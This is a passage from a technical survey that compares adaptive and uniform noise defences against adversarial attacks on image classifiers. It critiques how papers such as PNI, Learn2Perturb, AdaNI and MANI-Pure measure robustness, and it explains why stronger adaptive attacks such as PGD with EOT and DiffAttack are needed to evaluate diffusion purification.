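which falls as the noise grows. Its contribution to each update of $\theta$ is an increase of $\gamma/(2\tau\sqrt\theta)$. With $\gamma=0.0001$, the value used in the experiments, the increase is $0.0005/\tau$ when $\theta$ is 0.01 and $0.0001/\tau$ when $\theta$ is 0.25, so weak noise gets the stronger push. The divisor $\tau$ is a sum of the form $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ that gains a term each epoch, so the push fades slowly and the noise can settle.

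On the largest network tested, an 18-layer one, Learn2Perturb kept 56.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.4% for PNI and 43.9% for adversarial training alone. Its standard accuracy was 85.3%, two points below PNI's. (Some of the paper's other comparisons look unreliable. The figure 54.62 ± 0.06 appears six times, for two methods on three networks.)

Jeddi and colleagues also ran PGD with EOT, averaging 80 draws per step. Accuracy fell to 53.3% for Learn2Perturb and 48.7% for PNI. If these figures come from the same 18-layer network, averaging reduced Learn2Perturb's lead only from 6.6 points to 4.7.

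Their results against the Carlini–Wagner attack show how noise can make a weak attack look less effective than it is. This attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and by default it stops just past the decision boundary. Suppose the classifier is right when its score is positive, and the noise shifts the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. An attacked image with a score of −0.2 then gets the correct label 42% of the time, while a clean image with a score of 2.4 keeps it 99% of the time. If the attacker pushes the score down to −2, the attacked image gets the correct label only 2% of the time.

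The attack's confidence setting controls how far past the decision boundary it pushes an image. When the setting rose from 0 to 5, PNI's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 0.8%, and Learn2Perturb's fell from 83.6% to 34.8%. The network with adversarial training and no noise scored zero throughout, as expected when the attack has no limit on perturbation size. Most of PNI's apparent strength in this test came from perturbations that barely crossed the boundary.

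### Disturbing the strong features or the weak ones

PNI and Learn2Perturb keep their noise levels fixed after training. Two later schemes set the noise for each image according to how strongly each feature responds, but one adds more noise to strongly responding features and the other to weakly responding ones. Pixel Deflection and Divide and Conquer differ in the same way in how they treat image regions.

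In *AdaNI*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add more noise where the network's response is strong. They argue that noise at important locations in the feature map weakens an attack more than evenly spread noise does. In outline, the network computes a feature map, sets a noise strength for each location based on the response there, and adds random noise of that strength during both training and use. If the strength were proportional to the response, a feature of 4 would get four times as much noise as a feature of 1, and both would have the same signal-to-noise ratio. Uniform noise instead obscures weak features and barely changes strong ones.

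Li and colleagues compared the method with existing defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and Mini-ImageNet. They report that it was effective against PGD, AutoAttack and several attacks that do not use the network's gradients. In the abstract, they do not mention averaging gradients over the noise or comparing the method with the same total noise spread evenly.

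Liu, Gagnon and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance DNN Adversarial Robustness and Efficiency via Injecting Noise to Non-Essential Neurons*, take the other side. They hypothesise that only a few neurons (single output values of a layer) are essential to the prediction, and that the rest can tolerate noise. For a layer with inputs $x$ and exact output $z=Wx+b$, the method has four steps:

1. Multiply $x$ by a random matrix $P$ whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1, up to a common factor. This gives a much shorter vector at little cost.
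2. Compute a rough version of the output, $\tilde z=\tilde WPx+\tilde b$, with 4-bit weights. Training has already fitted $\tilde W$ and $\tilde b$ to bring $\tilde z$ as close as possible to $z$.
3. Mark the neurons with the largest values in $\tilde z$ as essential, by setting $m_i=1$ for those and 0 for the others.
4. Compute exact values for the essential neurons only, and use the rough values for the rest:

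$$z'=m\odot z+(1-m)\odot\tilde z .$$

For example, if four neurons have exact values 2.0, 0.9, −0.4 and 0.3 and rough values 1.8, 1.1, −0.2 and 0.1, and the method keeps one in four exact values, the output is 2.0, 1.1, −0.2 and 0.1. The "noise" is the approximation error. Because the network can skip most of the exact computation, disturbing 90% of the neurons also saves about 83% of the bit operations.

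Liu and colleagues started from adversarially trained networks, fitted the approximation for 50 epochs and fine-tuned for one more. They compared the result with two schemes that ignore importance. Random Self-Ensemble (RSE) is the design that Dziedzic and Krishnan call RobustNet, and Random Projection Filters randomises a random subset of the network's filters. On CIFAR-10 with a large network, WideResNet-34-10, and a budget of 8/255, the percentages classified correctly were:

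| Defence | One gradient step | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 61.04 | 55.25 | 52.52 |
| RSE | 61.25 | 58.39 | 60.13 |
| Random Projection Filters | 63.50 | 62.18 | 68.25 |
| 90% of neurons disturbed | 76.02 | 74.95 | 69.45 |
| 99% of neurons disturbed | 82.13 | 82.06 | 69.32 |

Accuracy was almost 13 points lower under AutoAttack than the unusually high 82% under PGD. Disturbing 99% of the neurons instead of 90% added seven points under PGD but none under AutoAttack. On the smaller ResNet-18, the version that disturbs 90% of the neurons scored 64.65% under AutoAttack, slightly below the 65.26% for Random Projection Filters.

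### Signs that the attack is failing

These results suggest that PGD was not working properly. Twenty steps of PGD should do clearly more damage than a single gradient step. Against the network without noise, they did, by almost six points, but with 99% of neurons disturbed, the difference was only 0.07 points. The method's lead over adversarial training on ResNet-18 also grew with the attack budget, from 22 points at 8/255 to 37 at 12/255 and 48 at 16/255. Since the baseline cannot score below zero, the defended network must have kept at least 48% accuracy at twice the budget it was trained for.

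The AutoAttack figures are not a reliable substitute. RSE and Random Projection Filters kept higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and should lower accuracy at least as much. Liu and colleagues ran the attacks with a software library's standard settings and do not mention averaging gradients or say which version of AutoAttack they used. If they used the version for deterministic networks, that would explain the higher accuracy.

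It is unclear whether their own defence needs averaging. According to the paper, $P$ stays constant after initialisation, so the same image always gives the same output, but the overview figure describes the noise as randomised. If $P$ is constant, the robustness theorem that Liu and colleagues cite does not cover the method, because the theorem assumes noise drawn at random, and something other than randomness must have weakened PGD. The code may have passed no gradient through the rough values, which would have left an attacker with gradients from only 1% to 10% of the neurons. In that case, the attacker could easily compute the missing gradients from $\tilde W P$.

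Adding noise to the essential neurons instead of the others ruined standard accuracy even at a 20% share, but accuracy under PGD still rose with the amount of noise. Liu and colleagues attribute that rise to damaged gradients, but the same explanation could apply to the version they recommend. Choosing the non-essential neurons clearly protected standard accuracy, but it is unclear whether it also improved robustness.

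The other comparison comes from a variant designed for faster hardware, which picks the essential neurons within groups of eight. With noise added to half the neurons, choosing freely across the layer gave 52.9% accuracy under PGD on ResNet-18, against 52.5% for adversarial training alone. Choosing four from each group gave 55.2%, with the same standard accuracy. The grouped choice is less precise, because in a group with five important neurons one of them receives noise, so better targeting did not increase measured robustness. Free selection had little effect at any share up to half, perhaps because the weakest neurons are often negative and the usual activation function already sets negative values to zero.

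The ruined standard accuracy that Liu and colleagues found is only weak evidence against AdaNI, even though AdaNI also disturbs strong features. They gave a finished network one epoch to adjust, whereas AdaNI's network trains with its noise, and Dziedzic and Krishnan found that training with the noise makes a large difference.

### Channel statistics and gradient damping

More recent work considers whole channels. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks shift the mean and standard deviation of a channel's features, measured on CIFAR-10 over 512 channels under 100 steps of PGD. The paper treats these statistics as uncertain and compares this approach with PNI and Learn2Perturb. The shift affects where noise should be placed, because independent noise on each feature largely cancels in the channel's mean. In a channel of 16 locations, independent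 noise with a standard deviation of 1 at each location gives the mean a standard deviation of only 0.25. Noise added to the mean itself moves all 16 values together, so it can produce shifts like those caused by attacks with much less disturbance overall.

Qassim, Reginal and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient Shielding for Consistent Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Learning*, also look for vulnerable channels but add no noise. During training, they measure how strongly the loss depends on each channel, blend the channel's features for an attacked image with those for the clean original, and scale down the gradients through the most sensitive channels. They report that accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 42.8% to 71.4%, while standard accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

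All three attacks listed in the abstract follow the network's gradients. If the damping stayed on during the attacks, it would have weakened them without changing any prediction, and an attacker could remove it from the gradient computation. The training procedure also generates attacked images for every batch, so part of the gain may come from those images, although Qassim and colleagues describe the method as avoiding full adversarial training.

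### Separating the noise from adversarial training

Adversarial training complicates nearly every comparison in this line of work because it raises robust accuracy far more than any choice of noise placement does. Rakin and colleagues compare PNI's 49.1% accuracy under PGD, on a wide version of their 20-layer network, with 40% for RSE. Only PNI's network had adversarial training, which is not part of RSE's design. Adversarial training without noise reached 46.1% on PNI's network, so only 3 of the 9 points can come from the noise. RSE's figure is also for a different network.

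A fairer design trains the same network with noise only, with adversarial training only, with both, and with neither. Even then, the two effects do not simply add up, because the noise changes the adversarial training. Attacks computed against a noisy network are probably weaker, so the network learns from milder examples. This would explain why PNI's network, with its noise switched off, had higher standard accuracy than the one with adversarial training alone but was almost eight points less robust. In six of the seven network sizes Rakin and colleagues tried, the network with its noise off was less robust than the one with adversarial training alone.

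Rakin and colleagues nevertheless concluded that PNI makes the network itself more robust rather than confusing the attack. They noted that PGD did more damage than a single-step attack, that black-box attacks (which do not see inside the network) did less damage than PGD, and that accuracy levelled off after about 40 steps of PGD. The black-box comparison is weak evidence when the defence is random. Dziedzic and Krishnan tried a black-box attack that moves along the decision boundary, and only about 20% of its starting images stayed misclassified when they ran the noisy network again. The best evidence for Rakin and colleagues' conclusion came later, from the EOT test by Jeddi and colleagues, in which PNI still had 48.7% accuracy. Much of the protection does seem real, but it depends on the noise, and the results with the noise off are hard to reconcile with the claim that the network itself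 is more robust.

Dziedzic and Krishnan came closest to the four-way design, testing on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with EOT in the attacks. Averaging the attack over 10 noise draws lowered RobustNet's accuracy by about ten points, and further draws had little effect. Adversarial training alone beat RobustNet alone under PGD, but RobustNet alone did better under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Combining the two beat PNI, which learns its noise levels, in most cases, even though the combination used a hand-picked noise level of 0.1 in every layer for CIFAR-10. This isn't a clean test of placement, because PNI adds noise to the weights and RobustNet adds it to the features.

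One ablation in *Learn2Perturb* holds adversarial training fixed and comes closer to varying only the placement of the noise. In this variant, the classification loss does not adjust the noise levels, leaving only the term that raises them. That term treats every feature alike, so if the levels start equal, the noise stays uniform across features. Letting the loss adjust the levels raised standard accuracy by about 2.5 to 3 points on the three networks tested, and accuracy under PGD by 0.9, 1.5 and 2.7 points. Because the loss tends to reduce noise, the learned version probably had less total noise, which could explain the gain in standard accuracy. Less noise would not normally raise accuracy under PGD as well, so placement may have helped, but the paper reports no EOT result for the uniform variant.

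## Measuring whether the noise matches the attack

Accuracy figures cannot easily show whether a defence benefits from placing noise better or from adding less of it, so a more direct test is to compare the noise with the adversarial perturbation. *MANI-Pure*, which derives its noise map from the image's frequency content, reports two comparisons. The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from adversarial noise, which was 0.1628 for adaptive noise and 0.4988 for uniform noise, where 0 means identical distributions. The second is a pair of heat maps of the pixel-by-pixel difference from the perturbation, in which the adaptive noise appears closer. *MANI-Pure* presents both as evidence that its noise suppresses perturbations precisely where they do harm.

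### What the divergence could be comparing

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z P(z)\,\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)} .$$

A researcher can turn an array of noise values into a distribution by counting how often each value occurs, but this gives no information about where the noise goes. Dividing the noise strength at each pixel by the total gives a distribution over positions, and doing the same at each frequency gives a distribution over frequencies.

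*MANI-Pure* does not state which distributions it compares, which comes first in the divergence formula, how many images it used or which attack produced the perturbations. Its appendix explains the heat maps but not the divergence, and the separate *MANI Pure supplement* has the same text. There appears to be no public code that would settle these questions.

*CLIPure* (2025), which purifies an image's representation inside CLIP, gives a short but full definition of its divergence. The first argument is the joint distribution of attacked and purified images, and the second is that of clean and attacked images. The divergence therefore measures how well purification reverses the attack.

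The order matters because the divergence is not symmetric. For two Gaussians centred on zero it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\ln\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sigma_P}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{2\sigma_Q^2}-\frac12 ,$$

where $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the standard deviations. With $\sigma_P=1$ and $\sigma_Q=2$ this gives 0.318, and swapping the two gives 0.807.

If the reported figures compare how often each value occurs, shuffling the noise among the pixels would leave the divergence unchanged, even if it moved all the strong noise from the object to the sky. Reversing the sign of every noise value would hardly change it either, since perturbations contain roughly as many increases as decreases. Yet adding an exact copy of the perturbation doubles the attack, while adding its negative cancels it.

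Such a divergence can also fall when the defender simply reduces the noise. In the Gaussian example, halving the width of the wider distribution reduces the divergence from 0.318 to 0. The figures in *MANI-Pure* could arise in the same way. If the noise and the perturbation were both Gaussian and the perturbation came first in the formula, uniform noise about 2.5 times as strong as the perturbation would give 0.4988, and noise about 1.6 times as strong would give 0.1628. Reducing the uniform noise by just over a third at every pixel would therefore produce the whole improvement without any targeting. The adaptive noise may well have been weaker, since the printed formulas for the noise map do not fix the total amount of noise.

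Real $\ell_\infty$ perturbations are far from Gaussian, which makes the divergence depend on the histogram's bin width. Most of their values are at $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so the histogram has two tall spikes. If the perturbation comes first in the divergence formula and each spike fits in one bin, halving the bin width adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the divergence from any smooth noise. The difference between the divergences for adaptive and uniform noise would stay the same, but neither value would mean much on its own.

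Suppose instead that the figures compare positions. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that uses the full budget everywhere is flat, and so is the strength of uniform noise, so their divergence should be 0. A single draw of the noise is not flat, however, because some values happen to be larger than others. Comparing the absolute values from one draw with a flat perturbation gives a divergence of 0.41 with the perturbation first and 0.28 with the noise first. An uneven noise map can only increase these divergences, so the lower figure for adaptive noise would require an uneven perturbation, such as an $\ell_2$ attack might produce.

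### What the heat maps show

The heat maps plot

$$D=N_{\text{inj}}-N_{\text{adv}},$$

the injected noise minus the perturbation, rescaled for display. This subtracts a fixed pattern from a random draw that knows nothing of its signs. At a pixel where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the perturbation is $\delta$, the average squared difference is $\sigma^2+\delta^2$. It is smallest when $\sigma$ is 0, so by this measure the best match to any attack is no noise at all.

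At realistic noise levels, the heat map also shows almost entirely noise. After DiffPure's usual 100 steps, the noise is about five times as large as an 8/255 perturbation, so the perturbation accounts for less than 4% of the average squared difference.

Rescaling may exaggerate the contrast. *MANI-Pure* does not state whether the two maps share a scale. If each map has its own, a few pixels with very strong noise would make the rest look pale. For example, if the largest difference is five times the next largest, dividing by the maximum leaves every other value at 0.2 or below. A fairer comparison would average the noise strength over many draws, use the same total noise for both schemes and show both maps on one scale.

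### Comparing direction and size

Cosine similarity treats the noise $N$ and the perturbation $\delta$ as long lists of numbers and measures how closely they point the same way:

$$\cos(N,\delta)=\frac{\sum_i N_i\delta_i}{\|N\|\,\|\delta\|}.$$

The cosine similarity between the noise and the adversarial perturbation is 1 when they point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are perpendicular. For random noise independent of the perturbation, it averages 0. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so for uniform noise the standard deviation of the cosine similarity is $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.018.

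Perturbations from different attacks resemble each other. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) compared perturbations of the same image and found average similarities between 0.43 and 0.64, measured only over the object and after averaging had removed the noise-like component. The paper notes that this component has almost no similarity from one perturbation to another.

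Defensive noise cannot reach such values by being well placed. A noise map sets the strength at each pixel but leaves the sign random, so the average cosine stays at 0 however good the map is. The squared cosine is more useful. Averaged over many draws, it is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i W_i^2\delta_i^2}{\sum_i W_i^2\;\sum_i\delta_i^2},$$

where $W_i$ is the noise strength at pixel $i$. Uniform noise gives 1/3,072. Confining the noise to the half of the pixels that contains the whole perturbation gives twice that. The formula depends only on whether strong noise coincides with large changes, so it is close to a correlation between the noise map and the size of the perturbation.

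That correlation fails for the most common type of attack. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes the single-step attack as moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Because every change is the same size, the correlation is undefined, and the averaged squared cosine is 1/3,072 for every noise map. PGD perturbations vary a little more in size, because some pixels change direction between steps and end below the limit, but these are mostly pixels where the gradient was weak or inconsistent. The correlation is more informative for $\ell_2$ attacks, which can concentrate their changes on some pixels.

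Noise that looks like the perturbation may match the wrong part of it. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) argues that the part that fools the network masks features of the object, while the noise-like part matters less. When perturbations were averaged over several models and enlarged for display, people named the object from the perturbation alone 80.7% of the time. A similarity score over the whole perturbation doesn't show which part the noise resembles.

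### Comparing the noise with the attack's effect

Since a change of $\epsilon$ may matter a great deal at one pixel and not at all at another, a better target is each pixel's contribution to the loss. With $g_i$ as the gradient at pixel $i$, a small perturbation changes the loss by approximately

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)\approx\sum_i g_i\delta_i .$$

A researcher can compute $g_i\delta_i$ for every pixel and correlate it with the noise map. This works even for a flat $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, where the product reduces to the size of the gradient at each pixel multiplied by $\epsilon$.

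The estimate is unreliable when the effect of changing one pixel depends on the change at another. Suppose part of the loss is the product of the changes at two pixels, each equal to 0.1, so their true combined effect is 0.01. At the clean image both gradients are 0, so the estimate assigns no effect to either pixel. At the attacked image it assigns 0.01 to each, for a total of 0.02, twice the true effect. Averaging the gradient along the path from the clean image to the attacked one gives 0.005 for each pixel, which adds up to the correct total.

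Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, took a similar average over many partial perturbations in which only some pixels had changed. They also measured the importance of whole regions more directly. They divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid and let the attacker change only selected cells. A cell is important if an attacker barred from it needs a much larger perturbation elsewhere. The increase depends on which other cells are open, so they averaged it over many selections to estimate the cell's Shapley value, which is a contributor's share of a joint result under a rule from game theory.

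The important cells were usually those with the largest changes for $\ell_2$ attacks, but usually not for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In one portrait, the perturbation covered the whole picture evenly, but the important cells were concentrated on the face.

Wang and colleagues then compared the maps for the two budgets, using three undefended networks and four datasets. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, then divided the sum of the smaller values at each point by the sum of the larger ones. The maps of importance scored between 0.68 and 0.76, and the maps of perturbation size between 0.47 and 0.67. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score 0.5, because the smaller of two such values averages one third and the larger two thirds. The important regions were therefore much more alike than chance would predict, but the perturbations were not. Each figure averages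 only ten images. If the finding holds more widely, a noise map that covers the important regions for one budget should also do fairly well for the other.

### Overlap between regions

When the defence uses a mask, as Divide and Conquer does, the obvious measure is how much the mask overlaps the region that matters to the attack. *Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images* (Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues, 2020) compared the region VGG-16 relied on for its prediction with the region the attack altered most. The measure was structural similarity, which compares local patterns and is 1 for identical maps and near 0 for unrelated ones. On three pairs of classes, the similarity averaged 0.19 to 0.30 for individual images and was below 0.1 when the maps of all images in a class were combined.

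*Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs* (2021) likewise found that the regions important for the correct label usually differed from those that pushed the network towards the attacker's target. A defence that bases its mask on strong activations may therefore miss the regions that matter to the attack, though strongly activated regions aren't necessarily the ones important for the correct label.

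The low similarity in the experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues is hard to interpret because they used the single-step attack, which changes pixels by the same amount. The size of the change could differ only at pixels that have no gradient or are already close to black or white, which the attack cannot push further. In images of handwritten digits, most of the background is black, so the experiment's "region of attack" may partly reflect brightness.

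They also tried blanking out the pixels that the attack altered but that did not seem to matter to the classification, and then attacked the modified images. For photographs of blood cells, accuracy under attack rose from about 6% to 46% for infected cells and from about 8% to 45% for healthy ones. It stayed at 3% for cats and fell from 7% to 3% for dogs. For one class of handwritten digits, accuracy after blanking was 93.75% without an attack and 100% with one. A working attack should not improve accuracy. The size of the steps between the digit results also suggests that the test used only about 32 images.

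*CAMERAS* (2021) confined PGD to the regions that its saliency maps marked as important, with a budget of 12/255, and the attack fooled the network as often as unrestricted PGD. Perturbing the salient regions was therefore enough for an attack, but an unrestricted attack might not have depended on them. The type of budget also affects where the perturbation falls. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) shows examples in which attacks with a limit on each Fourier component, instead of each pixel, were more concentrated on the object than ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

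An overlap score needs a baseline. Two masks that each cover half the image at random share a third of their combined area, so a score of 0.33 would be no evidence of targeting. Shifting the defence's mask sideways, wrapping it at the edge, gives a suitable control because it preserves the mask's size and shape.

### Overlap between spectra

The corresponding measure for frequencies calculates each band's share of the total power, once for the noise and once for the perturbation, then adds up the smaller share from each band. Identical spectra score 100%. If the perturbation has a quarter of its power in each of four bands, uniform noise scores 100%, while noise restricted to the top two bands scores 50%.

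This example may be close to the real situation. Yin and colleagues averaged the spectra of perturbations that fooled an ordinarily trained network and found the power spread evenly across frequencies. The perturbations were biased toward high frequencies only in comparison with natural images. Uniform Gaussian noise already matches a flat spectrum, and moving its power to high frequencies would make the match worse.

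Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, found that clean and adversarial images differ mainly at low frequencies, whereas *MANI-Pure* reports that the differences are concentrated at high frequencies. The noise formula printed in *MANI-Pure* gives a flat expected spectrum. If the experiments used that formula, then for any given attack, the adaptive and uniform noise would have the same spectral overlap with the attack when averaged over draws.

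The perturbation's power in a frequency band is also an imperfect guide to how much that band affects the network's output. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises earlier experiments in which ordinary networks were sensitive to noise at all but low frequencies, while adversarially trained ones were sensitive at low frequencies. A band with little of the perturbation's power could still cause much of the error, so the gradient-based estimate is as useful for frequencies as for pixels.

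### Deleting part of the perturbation

A deletion test alters attacked images to check whether the attack depends on the region that would receive strong noise. It removes the perturbation inside that region from images on which the attack succeeded, then counts how many regain the correct label. If the attack depends on that region, the count should be higher than when the perturbation is removed inside a shifted mask of the same size.

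*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) ran an early test of this kind on AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier. It computed a perturbation for the whole image, then kept only the part inside the object's bounding box or only the part outside it. The results suggested that the perturbation lined up with what the network responds to at the object's position but not elsewhere. The paper also raised the possibility that attacks just find effective changes more easily on the object, in which case background changes could work too.

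A deletion test measures the damage that the attack does in a region but not the damage that noise would do there. The table illustrates this difference by comparing the two regions of the twenty-pixel model. Its $\ell_\infty$ budget is raised from 0.1 to 0.25, which lets the attack succeed with a margin of −0.6.

| Measure | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the perturbation at each pixel | 0.25 | 0.25 |
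| Effect of the perturbation at each pixel | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Effect over the whole region | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Margin after deleting the perturbation there | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Margin after halving the region with noise | −1.1 | 0.2 |

Deleting the perturbation in either region restores the correct label. But adding noise to region A makes the error worse, because the noise removes more of the picture than of the attack. As before, choosing a region by the effect at each pixel selects the wrong one.

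A second test removes the picture's content instead of the perturbation. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) checked its saliency maps this way, replacing the marked regions of 5,000 ImageNet images with a constant colour, noise or blur. The network's score for the original class fell quickly. Applying both tests to the same noise map would show how much of the attack and how much of the picture's useful content lie under the strong noise. For diffusion purification, the altered picture should go through the denoiser before the network scores it, to allow for whatever the denoiser restores.

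### Which attack to compare with

Each of these measures needs a perturbation, and the choice of perturbation can determine the result. The easiest choice is one from an attack on the classifier alone, but noise that aligns well with that attack will not necessarily align with an attack on the whole defence.

Adversarial training changes where attacks perturb an image. Wang and colleagues grouped perturbation pixels that worked together and counted how many groups lay mainly on the object. On a dataset of everyday objects, the share was 56% to 66% for ordinary networks and 86% to 90% for adversarially trained ones. On photographs of birds, it rose from 63–69% to 79–85%. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an adversarially trained network also shifted towards low frequencies. Neither experiment involved a noise map, but a map derived from attacks on an ordinary network would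 have put the noise in the wrong place for many of the attacks on the trained one.

Alignment with an attack on the defence is harder to interpret, because a low value can be a good sign. In the $\ell_2$ version of the twenty-pixel model, erasing region B forced the attacker out of it, so the noise no longer overlaps with the attack. Whether this helps depends on how much larger a perturbation the attacker needs in A. The smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has length 0.85 without the defence and 1.00 with it.

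The region test by Wang and colleagues also measures how large a perturbation an attack needs, and researchers could adapt it to defensive noise. They would find the smallest perturbation that succeeds against the adaptive scheme, against uniform noise with the same standard accuracy, and against a shifted copy of the noise map. If the attacker needed a larger perturbation against the original map than against the shifted copy, the difference would be due to where the map places the noise. Apart from the divergence and heat maps in *MANI-Pure*, none of the experiments above measures how well defensive noise aligns with the attack. The others compare perturbations with saliency maps, objects or other perturbations.

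## Adaptive and uniform noise under adaptive attack

Adaptive noise beats uniform noise if it gives higher robust accuracy, at equal standard accuracy, against an attacker who knows the defence. Robust accuracy is hard to measure even for uniform noise. Published figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with the same type of classifier, range from 81% down to 47% depending only on the attack. Many of the gains claimed for adaptive noise are just a few percentage points, so a weak attack can easily produce or hide them.

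### The gradient through the noise map

To attack a uniform purifier, PGD needs gradients through the classifier and every denoising step. Against an adaptive scheme it also needs the gradient through the noise map, because changing a pixel also changes how much noise the defence adds. Take a single pixel with value $x$ and noise strength $s(x)$, so that its noisy value is $z=\sqrt a\,x+s(x)\,\varepsilon$. The gradient of the average loss is

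$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb E[L(z)]=\sqrt a\;\mathbb E[L'(z)]+s'(x)\;\mathbb E[\varepsilon L'(z)] .$$

The term with $\sqrt a$ is the direct effect of changing the pixel, which uniform noise has too. The term with $s'(x)$ is the effect of changing the noise. For Gaussian noise, $\mathbb E[\varepsilon L'(z)]$ equals $s(x)\,\mathbb E[L''(z)]$, so the attacker gains from stronger noise where the loss curves upwards and from weaker noise where it curves downwards. (In SSNI, $a$ also depends on the image and adds a further term.)

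EOT estimates the effect of the noise map much less accurately than the direct effect. Suppose that $L'(z)=1+0.2\,\varepsilon$. A single draw then estimates $\mathbb E[L'(z)]$, which is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and $\mathbb E[\varepsilon L'(z)]$, which is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 1.04. After the usual 20 draws, the error is 0.04 for the first quantity, or less than 5% of its value, and 0.23 for the second, which is more than its value. Reducing the second error to half the quantity would take about 110 draws. Using every draw twice, the second time with its sign reversed, takes less computation and cancels most of the error. Ten such pairs reduce it to 0.09.

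Tests of Divide and Conquer and SSNI used 20 draws, and tests of MANI-Pure used 10. That may be enough to estimate the direct effect but too few to estimate the effect through the map. In Divide and Conquer, the number of draws doesn't change the estimate of the map's effect unless the attacker replaces the threshold with a smooth curve, because the mask's derivative is otherwise zero.

An attacker also needs more draws when the noise is stronger. *NADD*, which amplifies uniform noise, conjectures that the extra noise plays an important role in "deceiving white-box attacks" that depend on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, some of the benefit comes from the attacker's estimation error, and an attacker who used more draws could remove it. Attacking every defence with 20 draws is therefore not an equal test. A tester should keep adding draws and iterations for each defence until its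 accuracy stops falling, repeat this with several attacks, and report the lowest accuracy.

### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

The table lists measurements of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with the WideResNet-28-10 classifier.

| Attack | Measurement | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Lee and Kim | 81.5 |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | Lee and Kim | 74.4 |
| AutoAttack | Lee and Kim | 63.6 |
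| Diff-PGD | Sun and colleagues | 55.0 |
| PGD with EOT, direct gradients | Sun and colleagues | 48.0 |
| DiffAttack | Sun and colleagues | 47.2 |
| PGD with EOT, direct gradients | Lee and Kim | 46.8 |

The largest correction came from replacing the adjoint method, whose numerical solver introduces errors. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a "surrogate process", which fits in memory because it removes the same total noise in fewer, longer steps. They then tested the perturbed image on the full defence, and the measured accuracy fell by 27.5 points.

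Solver errors can make a defence appear to improve robustness when it actually reduces it. Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, a defence that inserts a differential equation into the network. Under AutoAttack, the network kept 53.7% accuracy without SODEF. With SODEF, it kept 57.8% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but only 49.3% when the attack used exact gradients.

Lee and Kim found another reversal that is directly relevant to adaptive noise. GDMP, a uniform purifier, guides the denoising so that the result stays similar to the received image. They tested GDMP with guidance based on mean squared error, with guidance based on structural similarity, and without guidance.

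| Guidance in GDMP | Standard accuracy (%) | Under BPDA (%) | Under PGD with EOT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| Mean squared error | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| Structural similarity | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

An evaluator who ran only BPDA would have chosen structural similarity guidance, because it raises standard accuracy by six points with almost no apparent loss of robustness. The PGD results showed that the guidance was restoring the perturbation along with the image. Divide and Conquer also draws on the received image outside the mask during denoising, and FreqPure draws on its low frequencies. Their high standard accuracy could come with the same loss of robustness, so BPDA results are weak evidence that they are robust.

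*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) keeps the full chain of denoising steps and saves memory by recomputing it one step at a time. The attacker runs the purifier once, storing only the image at each step, then works backwards through the chain. For each step, the attacker rebuilds the calculation, passes the gradient through it, and discards it before moving on. The memory for gradient calculations therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps, but the method needs roughly one extra forward pass.

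A long chain can also distort the gradient. If every step shrinks it by 5%, only 0.6% remains after 100 steps, and if every step enlarges it by 5%, it grows 131-fold. PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so an even change of scale would do no harm, but different parts of an image can shrink at different rates. Kang and colleagues therefore gave the attack a second objective that acts inside the chain:

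$$L_{\text{dev}}=\mathbb E_t\big[\omega(t)\,d(x_t,x'_t)\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at time $t$ while noise is being added, $x'_t$ is the partly denoised image at the same noise level, $d$ is a distance and $\omega(t)$ is a weight. The attack increases the distance between these two images so that the purifier reconstructs the wrong image. Applying this objective at times spread over the whole chain worked better than applying it only at the beginning or end.

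Kang and colleagues report that DiffAttack lowered robust accuracy further than the best earlier attacks, by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 on ImageNet. In tests by Sun and colleagues, DiffAttack appeared about as strong as PGD with direct gradients against DiffPure, but it was much weaker against GDMP, leaving 54.3% accuracy where PGD left 36.7%. No attack in their tests was strongest against every purifier, so each defence needs to be tested against several attacks.

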